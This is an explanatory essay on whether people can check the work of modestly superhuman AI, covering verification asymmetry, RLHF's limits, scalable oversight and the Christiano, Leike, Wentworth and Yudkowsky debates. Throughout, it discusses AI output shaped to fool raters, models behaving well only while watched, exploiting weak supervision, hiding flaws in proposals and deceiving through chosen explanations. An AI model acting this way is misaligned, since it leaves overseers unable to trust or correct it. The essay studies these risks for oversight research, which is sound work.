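# Can humans check the work of AI systems somewhat more capable than themselves? Verification and the comparison with apes

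## Checking work that one could not have produced

Factoring whole numbers is a standard example of work that is much harder to do than to check. The number 8051 is the product of two primes, and someone who looks for them by trying the primes in order fails twenty-two times before reaching 83. Someone who is told that 8051 = 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference becomes extreme with larger numbers. Cook writes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that when two primes have 1,000 digits each, confirming that they are the factors of their product takes a split second but finding them is practically impossible, and that the security of the internet depends on this.

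In AI research, generation means producing a piece of work, and verification means checking whether it is correct or good. The distinction matters because AI systems now do some tasks better than the people who have to judge the results. The checker is the person or weaker system that judges the work, and the capability gap is the difference in ability between the producing system and its checker. Researchers disagree about how large a gap a checker can cope with. If most checking is as easy as that one multiplication, people could supervise systems well above their own level, but if it takes nearly as much skill as producing the work, supervision fails soon after the systems pull ahead.

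Factoring is a favourable case because it belongs to NP, which *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* describes as roughly the class of algorithmic problems with easily verified solutions. Much of the work people care about is not guaranteed to be easy to verify. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Wei compares the effort of doing a task with the effort of checking it. A sudoku is slow to solve but easy to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes the same work as doing the addition. Some claims take far more effort to test than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

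Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases spares a reviewer from reading a program line by line. Cook adds that some optimization methods output a certificate along with the answer, so that a phone can confirm what a large computer found. It is usually harder to certify that a problem has no solution, or that a program has no security holes, because the checker has to know that the search missed nothing.

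### What the checker examines, and who made it

Inspection means examining a plan or product before anyone uses it. An outcome check means using it and observing the result. The same object can be easy to check in one way and hard in the other. Wei notes that a layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works, although writing the code takes a team of engineers many years. It would be much harder for a layperson to check the site by reading that code. Chess is also easy to judge by outcome. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how to train AI systems on work that people struggle to evaluate, Leike remarked that nobody has to understand a strategy to see who won.

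Outcome checks come late, though, and cover only what the user observes. A website can work for every visitor and still leak their passwords. With a bridge design, or a plan for keeping a powerful AI system under control, a bad outcome may be the very harm that the check should have prevented, so people have to rely mostly on inspecting the design or plan before it is used.

How well inspection works depends on where the work came from. Even honest mistakes can be hard to find. Mathematicians generally accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ) for eleven years before someone refuted it. But honest mistakes can occur anywhere, including where a careful reader looks. Adversarial output is work shaped to pass the check whether or not it is good, so its flaws tend to be where the checker does not look.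 Output can be adversarial without any intent to deceive. A process that generates thousands of candidates and keeps those the checker rates highest will keep bad work that the checker overrates along with the good work. Factoring avoids this problem because multiplying the proposed factors exposes a wrong answer, no matter who proposed it.

A check that complete also removes the need to judge the system that produced the work. Lecture slides from the University of Ottawa describe a practical version called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. The user has to trust the small program that checks the proof, but not the compiler or the prover. If the code is corrupted in transit but the proof still passes the check, the code is still safe, though it may no longer do what its author intended, because the proof guarantees only that the code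 obeys the policy.

Checking a whole system takes more work than checking one piece of its output. The abstract of a research award on program checking, in the grants database Grantome, contrasts a checker that tests a program's output on one particular input with formal verification, which establishes before the program runs that it is correct on every input. The checker runs the program on several related inputs and compares the answers. For example, if a multiplication program gives 8051 for 83 × 97, a checker could have it compute 83 × 50 and 83 × 47 and see whether the results add up to 8051. If they do, that is evidence that this product is correct, but not that the program's next answer will be.

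With AI systems, good work is even weaker evidence that the system itself is good. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano (2022) accepts that at some level of capability an AI with almost any motives would perform well in training, because performing well preserves its influence. We could then infer little from its good work about what it would do once nobody was checking. That is acceptable for someone who wants a single proof, but not for someone who plans to let the system act unsupervised for a month.

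### Ways of being somewhat better than people

A modestly superhuman system is better than the best human experts at a task, but still comparable to them. This definition doesn't specify what the system's advantage consists of. Christiano thinks it very unclear whether AI systems will understand many things that humans do not. They might understand roughly what humans do, only slightly better, or they might understand less and compensate by being much faster. He expects AI's high speed and low cost to let it transform the world well before it needs a superhuman understanding of most of the world.

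An AI system's deeper understanding is the hardest advantage for a checker to deal with, because the checker may lack the concepts that the work relies on and may not know which questions to ask. Extra time helps only if the checker can use it to learn those concepts. The system can explain its work, but the checker must then check the explanation too. Where the outcome can be checked reliably, as in chess, the checker does not need that understanding.

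Speed creates a problem even when the checker understands everything. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions by itself, may finish before anyone has read its first step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this, along with work outside the reviewer's expertise, among the situations in which human supervision does not scale easily. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the scholar Kolt for the point that monitoring highly capable agents at superhuman speed and scale will be costly, and that human oversight is not an adequate solution on its own. Making the agent wait for approval at every step would restore the check but give up most of the speed.

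Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They report that AI already writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own figures, and that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. Comments per line are a rough measure, since cleaner code may need fewer of them. But a reviewer who has time to read only one change in twenty, chosen at random, can get a fair idea of average quality and still have only a 5% chance of opening the one change that contains a planted flaw.

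An AI system may also draw on more fields than any one person knows. Experts may then be able to check each part of its work, but no single expert can verify the whole. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes this problem and proposes dividing the checking by expertise and using complementary labels, which record what an answer is not. For example, a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's illness may still be able to rule out heart disease. This approach depends on the experts together covering all of the work, and they can all miss a mistake in how the parts fit together.

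### Why human checking matters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Christiano counts it among the field's basic difficulties that an AI trained to optimize for human scores will eventually learn the errors in those scores rather than the behaviour its trainers intended. Leike expected RLHF to start failing roughly where tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably, because progress in AI does not by itself improve people's ability to evaluate. Beyond that point, training would favour answers that merely look good to the raters, and so would accidentally produce adversarial output.

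Checking work in smaller pieces can sometimes produce better feedback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites research in which supervising the intermediate steps of mathematical reasoning outperformed supervising only the outcomes. But this requires steps that somebody can mark right or wrong, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that open-ended agent work often has none.

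Human ratings matter most where no automatic check exists. Wei claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He considers a task more verifiable when, among other things, people agree on what a good solution is and checks are fast and have little noise. If he is right, AI systems will improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check, and people will be left to judge the cases that are disputed or slow to check.

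Being able to check AI work matters more if people delegate alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some researchers hope to hand much of it over to AI. Leike wanted to do so because some alignment problems may have no solution simple enough for humans to think of in the time available. He also raised the obvious objection that an AI trained this way has an incentive to propose methods that look good to people but contain a fundamental flaw they would struggle to find. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, treats trouble with evaluation as a possible barrier to automating this research, and stresses that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

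Accepting a bad proposal could be much worse than rejecting a good one, because it could mean building the next generation of systems on a method that does not work. Rejecting a good proposal only means another attempt, which takes little human effort when a machine makes the attempts. Some AI research has already been delegated to AI systems. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

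Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker checkers judge stronger systems reliably, usually with help from AI. Leike gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base and another model that looks for bugs in it. A person can confirm a bug more easily when the second model identifies the line and provides an input on which the code fails. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker checker, called the judge. In nested oversight, each system in a chain oversees one somewhat stronger than itself. In all of these methods, the helper may be untrustworthy too, and *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor. As a modest precaution, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) instructed people who were answering questions about a story with an AI assistant to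 ask for verbatim quotations and then search the text to confirm that they were real.

### Elo ratings

Claims about small and large capability gaps need a unit, and researchers often borrow one from chess. An Elo rating, named after the chess master and physics professor Arpad Elo, is a number on a scale where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

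expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a gap of 400 points the exponent is −1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and the weaker player's is about 0.09. The ratio between them is ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies it by ten again. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player about 0.76, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess.

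The human range, the spread of ability between ordinary and the best human performers at a task, can be wide on this scale. In July 2015 Magnus Carlsen had a World Chess Federation rating of 2853, about 600 points above strong tournament players rated in the middle of the 2200s. The formula gives him an expected score of about 0.97 against them. However, ratings only compare players within one pool, so 400 points in one game need not represent the same difference in skill as 400 points in another.

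A rating for producing work also does not settle how well someone can check it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model oversight as a game between a checker and a system that tries to get past it. They give each AI model separate ratings as a checker and as an evader, and compare both with its rating for general ability. A checker 400 points behind in general ability might therefore lose much less often than ten times in eleven, or more often, depending on the task.

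## The view that checking is easier than producing

Yudkowsky argued that if an AI system proposed a pivotal act, a single decisive step that greatly reduces the danger from later AI systems, people could not verify it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He appeals to practical experience of research and development, where he finds verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", and he sees no reason why contributions to alignment research would be different. The post gives little argument for this, and Christiano adds that the point is not part of his central plans for alignment. He gave his reasons later, when a reader asked for five or ten examples from different fields.

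### Christiano's examples and their conditions

Christiano began with computer science papers. In theoretical computer science, which he knows best, he thinks even a mediocre researcher who couldn't come up with an important new idea can recognize one before anyone has formalized it. To evaluate a machine learning paper, a reader usually needs more than the paper itself, such as the code or an independent replication.

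He thinks software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use the program and the programmers clearly explain what they did and why and write good tests. In physics, confirming that general relativity or quantum mechanics explains known phenomena is much easier than inventing either theory. Following how results from the Large Hadron Collider support a particular claim is easier than designing and building the collider.

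His hardware examples were a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI systems) and a quantum computer. He thinks it is completely clear that checking these is easier than producing them if the checker can run experiments on the finished machine. He thinks this is almost certainly also true when the checker sees only the design and the manufacturing process, but says he has less first-hand experience of that. He admits that the evidence is less objective for philosophy papers, speculation about the future and ideas about alignment, and that other people have different intuitions. Such work still seems to him meaningfully easier to evaluate than to produce, particularly if its authors have to justify it convincingly.

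How easy it is to check work depends on the kind of check available. Using a program, testing a chip and replicating a result are all outcome checks. Explanations and tests come from the producer, so they are weaker evidence if the producer is trying harder to pass the check than to be right. Physicists can rely on measurements, but some come from instruments that took years to build, and the check is easy only for someone who can use the data. For philosophy and alignment ideas, the checker depends mostly on inspection, and Christiano's own claim is weaker there.

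Christiano thinks outcome checks are possible for part of alignment research. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments before then. For example, researchers can study toy models of alignment failures and test whether their methods for understanding a model's internals meet a set standard. However, he expects that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment. A bad approach to alignment would then not lead to commercial failure, and people would have to settle some of the highest-level questions by careful reasoning.

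### Leike's case for delegating alignment research

In his talk, Leike presents it as a general principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and says this holds across many domains. He argues that professional sport depends on the principle, because if judging play were as hard as playing well, nobody would know which athletes were good. A shopper can also work out which smartphone he prefers much more easily than he could build one. Leike mentions exceptions too. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than deciding whether a signature is genuine. Someone in the audience countered that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them. Leike thinks the important question is whether the principle fails for the work that people want from AI, and he claims that it holds for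 academic research, including alignment research.

His plan for AI safety depends on that claim. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to help people find better alignment techniques. People could leave part of the problem to the system, but they would need to recognize a good technique when it produced one. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes Leike acknowledging the downside that a system with a similar design might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment.

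Christiano shared much of this hope, but he warned that alignment work might be very hard to oversee because it is hard to tell what counts as progress. He wanted people to keep doing the research themselves, partly so that they would know what to look for. If he is right, handing all the work to AI systems would gradually make people worse at checking it.

Leike also argues that alignment research must be easier to evaluate than to generate. Otherwise, people with good ideas could not convince anyone else, and everyone would have to come up with the same ideas separately. This argument is reasonable for ideas from well-meaning people, but a participant in the online discussion of his essay replied that people may judge such ideas more reliably than proposals from a somewhat superhuman model trying to get the highest possible score. Readers of a colleague's paper usually rely on the author's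 honesty, even if they never think about it.

In the same discussion, Leike separated a strong version of his claim from a weaker one. The strong version says that people without AI help would never accept a bad alignment proposal, though they might reject many good ones. If that were true, RLHF should in principle be enough for his minimal product. Leike thought it was probably false, though he was less sure it was false for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. The weaker version says that people with AI help are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic that this would be enough to supervise superhuman alignment research.

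The talk explains how this help would work by sorting tasks into levels. People can reliably judge level-one tasks by themselves. They can judge level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, such as finding bugs that a person can then confirm. At level two, people could get alignment research free of any flaws they could confirm if someone pointed them out. Leike thinks level two alone would probably get us quite far.

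But people would have to know a task's level, and Leike does not know how they would. He worries that a model could learn to recognize when a task is too hard for its current supervision and exploit that. He points out that managers already have to assess experts in fields they do not know. An audience member said that he judges claims about quantum gravity by getting two physicists to argue. But Leike doubts that society has a good way to tell which economic policies are good, and he guesses that people get worse at evaluation at higher levels.

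Leike also proposed a way to measure whether assistance helps evaluators. Researchers take a real answer from an AI system and make a second version with a deliberate flaw. They show each evaluator only one version, without saying which, and compare how often people find the flaw with and without an assistant. In an early study of text summaries, people found more flaws when they had critiques written by a model, though Leike described the effect as still subtle. An audience member noted that evaluators might detect the edit without understanding the flaw. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the ones an AI system would produce under pressure to pass the check.

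### Selecting documents by how good they look

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Leike's plan would reward proposals that merely look good, a danger Leike acknowledges. Wentworth asked Christiano to imagine every possible 10-page document and keep only those that a human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals. He argued that nearly all of these would be bad, because actually being good is an additional, complicated requirement, and with so many possible documents, each such requirement makes the remaining set exponentially smaller. He thought that giving the evaluator some assistance would make little difference.

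Another participant made the same argument with numbers, counting selection in bits. One bit of selection cuts the number of candidates in half. There are 2^10,000 possible texts that are 10,000 bits long. Suppose that 2^1,000 of them are coherent English, that 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of those are correct. Then

share of promising proposals that are correct = 2^100 / 2^200 = 2^(−100)

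or about one in 10^30. Selecting for a promising appearance provides 9,800 bits of selection, but reaching the correct proposals takes 9,900. The last 100 bits have to come from something that depends on whether the proposal is correct.

More time for review would help. The same participant gave illustrative guesses, not based on data: 2^300 proposals might get past the evaluation used in training, 2^250 might still pass after Christiano had thought about them for a day, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. If 2^100 proposals were correct, only about one in 10^15 of those that passed five years of review would be correct.

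Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to human authors, which implies that when a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, the result will almost always be persuasive but bad. He thought this was only partly true. An author doesn't pick a document at random from all those that would pass. The participant who supplied the numbers similarly assumed that truth-seeking researchers reach only a tiny part of the persuasive proposals, and that most of what they reach is correct. So the count shows that a huge number of persuasive bad documents exist, but not how often a particular person or AI system would write one. Christiano suggested estimating this by thinking about delegating to sociopathic humans, or to people with slightly different strengths.

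Wentworth answered that human authors can examine the reasoning behind their own proposals, so they can trust the process as well as the result. He added that people find it harder to fake a whole line of thought than a conclusion. He expected this to be much less true of an AI system, which might reason so differently from people that it could imitate a human argument more easily than follow one.

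Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about how good a reviewer must be for evaluation to be easier than generation. Christiano thought that how well people can evaluate claims about alignment "absolutely determines" whether delegating the work is easier than doing it. He thought it was obviously wrong to say that evaluation is no easier than generation unless the reviewer is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that their wider disagreement depended on this point.

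How much the count matters depends on how strongly the process selects for approval. Picking the draft a reviewer rates highest out of 1,024 applies only ten bits of selection, so the result still depends mostly on the kind of drafts the system tends to write. Training a system for a long time against the same reviewer can apply much more selection, which makes Wentworth's worry more serious.

### When fooling a checker is harder than doing good work

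Another reader asked Christiano whether verification is still easier when the producer is adversarial. He answered that it depends on what the producer wants. If someone tries as hard as possible to make AI hardware that people will think is useful, he expects the result to be useful in most cases. He thinks this is very probably true even of aliens whose abilities differ greatly from ours. Someone who wants the hardware to seem useful but be useless could succeed, but this appears to be much harder than making useful hardware. Christiano thinks it would still be much easier to recognize a sound argument that the hardware is useless than to make the deceptive hardware.

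A producer that cares only about approval tends to take the easiest route to it, so the checker gets good work if that is easier to produce than a convincing fake. Christiano accepts that fooling people is easier when the evaluation is short. When it is long and includes equally well-informed critics who look for holes, he thinks doing good work quickly becomes easier, although this depends on the kind of work. For example, a confident summary may satisfy a referee who reads only the abstract. But if the referee repeats the experiment, the authors need a claim that correctly predicts the result, and the simplest way to get one is usually to work out what is true.

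This protects people much less against a producer that wants to cause harm, because such a producer may accept the extra effort and doesn't need to fake the whole product. A chip could work perfectly in every test and still contain a hidden circuit that leaks data, and it might cost hardly more to make than a chip without one. The defender has to search the whole product for a single flaw that the attacker can put all its effort into hiding.

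Supporters of the view respond that the same principle applies to checking itself, because a security hole, like any other bug, is much easier to confirm than to find. People then need a helper that can find the hole and is willing to report it.

A critic in the discussion of Leike's essay thought that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, citing cryptography as an example. He estimated that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort of learning to recognize a good cipher, and noted that there is still no proof that AES is secure. Christiano had no doubt that recognizing good ciphers is easier than generating them. He added that many historical failures in cryptography involved fairly obvious gaps, and that people would have searched for better alternatives with cheap AI labour.

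This disagreement is partly about how much of the effort behind a check to count. Experts who already know which attacks to look for can examine a new cipher much faster than they could learn about those attacks from scratch. In alignment research, much of the equivalent knowledge does not exist yet, so the people who check the first AI proposals may have to develop it as they go.

Christiano thinks recognizing good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not in fields where everything depends on complicated judgements. He places alignment somewhere in between, though different kinds of alignment research seem to him to differ a lot in this respect. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is similarly optimistic about empirical alignment research, because it resembles ordinary science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating.

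### Easier does not mean easy

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than his slogan. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this is completely different from claiming that checking is easier than producing. Christiano had made much the same distinction in his earlier exchange with Wentworth, saying that recognition can be non-trivial without being as hard as generation.

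If a machine takes ten years to design and one year to check thoroughly, checking it is ten times easier than designing it, but an inspector who has one afternoon still cannot tell whether it is safe. Knowing how much easier checking is than designing helps people decide whether to delegate the design, but not whether to switch the machine on.

Shah applied the distinction to household goods, which Wentworth had said often have flaws that buyers don't notice. Shah did not much care whether his refrigerator had such flaws, unless creating a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. This makes sense for refrigerators, because a hidden flaw is usually a nuisance and few people could build a better one. It is less reassuring for an AI system that could do irreversible harm, because people who can't build a better one can still choose not to use it.

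Shah also argued that the case for delegating safety research does not depend on checking being easy. Suppose people have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and need to align systems four times as smart. If they failed to align the current systems, more research by humans alone probably won't change much. If they succeeded, they will do better with those systems' help. The argument assumes that AI progress has no very sudden jumps. It also leaves out the possibility that people don't know whether they succeeded. If they wrongly believe they did, they may let a misaligned system design its successor when they could have stopped. Shah accepts that the difficulty of checking does matter for whether people should try to slow AI progress.

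Others also doubted Wentworth's description of Christiano. One commenter said that Christiano does not think verification is generally easy and that he takes hiring seriously because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Another noted that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after he started working for the US government, so his published writing may no longer match his beliefs.

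In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, a collection of his short posts, Shah also compares relying on AI for safety research to relying on new employees. An employer may hire someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. Shah thinks this risk is more severe with AI and that people need to mitigate it, but it does not change his overall attitude to delegation. However, employers can often learn from a bad hire and replace the person, which may not be possible with a powerful AI system.

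## The view that the outputs that matter cannot be checked

Yudkowsky thinks that ordinary research and development, which Christiano relies on, is a poor guide to the work people would most need from a powerful AI system. He gave his reasons in 2022, in a long list of arguments that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. His example of a large enough task is destroying all the world's GPUs, so that nobody else can build a dangerous system. He uses it to indicate how capable the system would have to be, and doesn't recommend doing it. People can't do anything on that scale today, so the system would have to find a way that they haven't thought of.

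### The argument from missing knowledge

Three consecutive entries in Yudkowsky's list explain why people could not check such a plan. With an unstated step filled in, the argument is:

1. A plan is worth requesting from a powerful AI system only if people could not have devised it and carried it out themselves.
2. Such a plan relies on facts that the system has discovered and people do not know. At a minimum, the system knows that these actions lead to the result people want.
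3. The plan takes effect in the real world, which is vast and which people only partly understand.
4. People who lack the facts that a plan relies on cannot work out all of its effects by examining it.
5. People can safely approve a plan by examining it only if they can work out all of its effects.
6. Therefore, people cannot safely approve a plan worth requesting by examining it.

Yudkowsky never states the fifth step outright, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

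Another entry in the list describes a design that people could see in full and still not understand. People in the thirteenth century could not have told from correct plans for an air conditioner why cold air would come out, because they did not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands. A smith could have checked every pipe against the drawing without learning this. Yudkowsky is most worried about the human mind, which people also understand poorly, because an AI system might influence its operators by a method that they would not recognize even if they saw it in advance. He accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe.

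The smith could, however, switch the machine on and feel the cold air. Yudkowsky's argument is about inspection, and checking the outcome doesn't require knowing the physics. But the smith would learn only about the effects he could observe. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as coolants around 1930. The machines worked well, and the engineers who designed them knew exactly why the air came out cold, but chemists didn't realize until 1974 that the escaping gases could destroy the ozone layer.

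### How much a checker has to foresee

Nobody foresees every effect of an ordinary plan either. A city that approves a bridge doesn't know how it will affect house prices or where people work, but it can still check that the bridge will carry the traffic. Yudkowsky himself says that people couldn't be sure of foreseeing all the effects of a plan made by a human as smart as themselves who was trying to fool them. If approving a plan safely required foreseeing all its effects, people could hardly ever approve each other's plans. He also doesn't demand certainty, since elsewhere in the list he says he would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

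A more reasonable version of the fifth step would require people to be fairly confident that none of the effects is disastrous. Whether missing knowledge rules out that confidence depends a lot on whether the planner is honest. An honest planner has already tried to avoid disasters, including some that the checker would never think of, while a hostile planner can hide harm among the effects that the checker cannot foresee. The argument is therefore much stronger if the AI system may be misaligned, and people usually inspect its plan because they don't know whether it is.

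Even an honest planner can overlook something. Yudkowsky observed, according to a reviewer of his exchange with Christiano, that an overlooked factor in a rocket's design is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it use less fuel. The reviewer, who is closer to Yudkowsky on many points, still thought that verification is easier than generation and that Yudkowsky had failed to acknowledge this.

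The fourth step is also false for some kinds of work. In factoring, for example, the answer supplies the missing fact. Some alignment research might be like this, since readers of a good paper learn what the researchers found out. A plan of action is less likely to be, because it can work without explaining why it works.

Many alignment researchers doubt that such an ambitious plan is needed. They expect AI abilities to grow gradually, with plenty of early warnings, so that safety can come from many smaller contributions. Each contribution would rely on fewer unfamiliar facts and be easier to check. Yudkowsky replies that anything weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop someone else from building a dangerous system soon afterwards.

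### Step-by-step explanations and Kempe's proof

An AI system could also teach people the facts they lack. The thirteenth-century smith could learn that air heats up when compressed and confirm it with a piston in a tube. After enough lessons like this, he would understand the plans. But the lessons might take years, and the teacher would choose what to include. Yudkowsky notes that an AI system that understands its situation can select its visible outputs to deceive, and those outputs would include its explanations.

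Explanation works best when a reader can check each step separately, as in a formal proof, where fixed rules determine whether each line follows. The reviewer doubts that most reasoning works this way. To follow a complicated informal argument, a reader may have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, which they can't learn from any one small piece of the argument.

Even in mathematics, expert readers can miss a mistake in a proof that is laid out in full. Alfred Kempe, a barrister and amateur mathematician, published his proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. He started from the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Suppose every other region already has one of the four colours. If this region's neighbours have three colours or fewer between them, it can take an unused one. If they have all four, other regions have to change colour until one becomes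 available.

Kempe did this with what are now called Kempe chains. A red-green chain starts at a red neighbour and includes every region you can reach from it through only red and green regions. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid and turns the red neighbour green. With four neighbours, this makes red available unless the chain also contains the green neighbour, which would turn red. In that case, the chain separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so a blue-yellow swap starting at the blue neighbour turns it yellow without changing the yellow one, and blue becomes available. This part of the proof is correct.

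When a region has five neighbours, one colour appears twice among them. If that colour is blue, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps to remove it, exchanging blue with yellow in one chain and blue with green in another. Each swap is valid by itself, but he overlooked that one may turn a yellow region blue while the other turns an adjacent green region blue. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890 and gave a map on which Kempe's method fails.

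Kempe's readers knew every concept in the proof, and he was not trying to fool them. Someone who checked the two swaps one at a time would have found nothing wrong with either. Colouring more maps was also unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976. A tester would have had to apply Kempe's own method to the right kind of map. Once Heawood had found such a map, other mathematicians could confirm the flaw fairly easily. This fits Leike's hope that an assistant could find flaws for people to confirm.

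The mistake was probably easier to find than the eleven years suggest, since people tend not to search hard for errors in a result they already believe. But a system trying to hide a flaw could choose one at least as subtle as Kempe's, and AI developers are unlikely to spend eleven years checking each proposal.

### Small trials

Yudkowsky thinks small trials wouldn't work for the plans he has in mind. Doctors can try a new drug on a few hundred patients before they prescribe it to millions, and the trial can reveal effects that nobody predicted, even if the doctors don't understand everything the drug does in the body. But nobody could try and fail a thousand times to destroy the world's GPUs, because other people would notice. He also expects some problems to appear only when a system is capable enough to be dangerous. For example, a system might behave well until it has a real opportunity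 to replace its programmers. He accepts that researchers could deliberately provoke some of these problems in weaker systems, but they would have to predict which problems to look for, and their solutions would have to keep working in stronger systems.

His case against outcome checks therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do and how much systems change as they become more capable. The case is weaker for work that people can easily try out and reverse, such as the experiments on toy models that Christiano has in mind.

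In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the idea of delegating alignment. They argue that an AI of only human ability could not solve the alignment problem, and that people could not trust an AI smart enough to solve it until someone had already solved it. But people might not need to trust the AI if they could check its solution, as they can with factoring. Yudkowsky and Soares need something like the argument from missing knowledge to rule this out. Yudkowsky recommends stopping and enhancing human intelligence before going further, which would also produce better checkers.

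### A client who does not know what to ask for

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that the main obstacle to delegating alignment research is the ignorance of the people who order the work. This objection applies even if the AI system is neither hostile nor especially clever. He begins with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. An expert who cared only about being paid could draw something that satisfied her.

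His AI example is deliberately cruder than the mistakes he expects in practice. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed, and the model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds that it isn't planning to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. But the answer was never a prediction of what the action would do, and nobody thought to check whether the model was addressing the question.

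According to Wentworth, this ignorance also makes it hard to choose an expert. He quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who argued that a company whose managers lack taste can't get beautiful products by hiring a good designer, because the managers won't recognize one. Similarly, raters who can't tell expert thinking about alignment from a good imitation can't reliably train an AI system to produce the real thing. Trial and error doesn't help, because the raters don't notice the errors.

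Better tools could prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth recalls a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But the designer had to know about the mistake first, and in alignment the designer would need to be an expert or work closely with one. Wentworth therefore advises people who want to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, and he expects even partial understanding to help.

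One reader objected that this argument proves too much, since most white-collar jobs consist of thinking that someone has successfully delegated. Another said that if people can't check alignment work well enough to delegate it to AI, they can't solve the problem themselves either. Wentworth replied that this might be true at any given moment, but that people can learn and then delegate more.

A review posted below *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* suggests training an AI system to explain its answers as usefully as possible for its audience. The reviewer cautions that people could test the explanations in familiar subjects but would have to rely on them in alignment, where they can't reliably test whether the training worked. The reviewer concludes that delegation might still help cautious developers who move one step at a time and guard against deception, but a reckless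 company might simply ask its AI system for a plan and get a reckless one.

### Keyboards, chairs and air conditioners

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth applies the same reasoning to the things in his house, including his keyboard, water bottle, flip-flops and refrigerator. He claims that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way worth paying to fix. Companies have little reason to fix these problems because buyers don't know what to look for.

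Wentworth's clearest example is ergonomics. His neck has often become sore at a desk, and after some investigation he found that he had been bending it, without realizing, to see a badly placed screen. A buyer who tried the same desk and chair in a shop for five minutes would probably find them comfortable. Checking outcomes works poorly here because the pain comes later and its cause isn't obvious. In another example from the discussion, the cause is even harder to find. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, the worker who made the yellow connector still doesn't know whether he did his job properly.

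Several readers thought Wentworth set the wrong standard. A person can tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make one, and people are much better off buying things than making everything themselves. One reader said that when he looks into popular products, he mostly finds advantages he hadn't known about. Wentworth agreed that every product has some desirable properties that are easy to check, but said these usually don't include everything that matters to the buyer.

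Both sides can be right about household goods, since a chair can be a good purchase and still hurt the buyer's neck. Wentworth considers his claim testable but says that testing it would take a lot of work, because someone would have to research many different products in depth. So far, the evidence is mostly personal impressions. Buyers also don't have to do all the checking themselves. Few people could inspect a refrigerator's wiring, but testing laboratories can, and manufacturers know in advance what the laboratories will look for. Nobody yet has a comparable list of faults to test for in alignment research.

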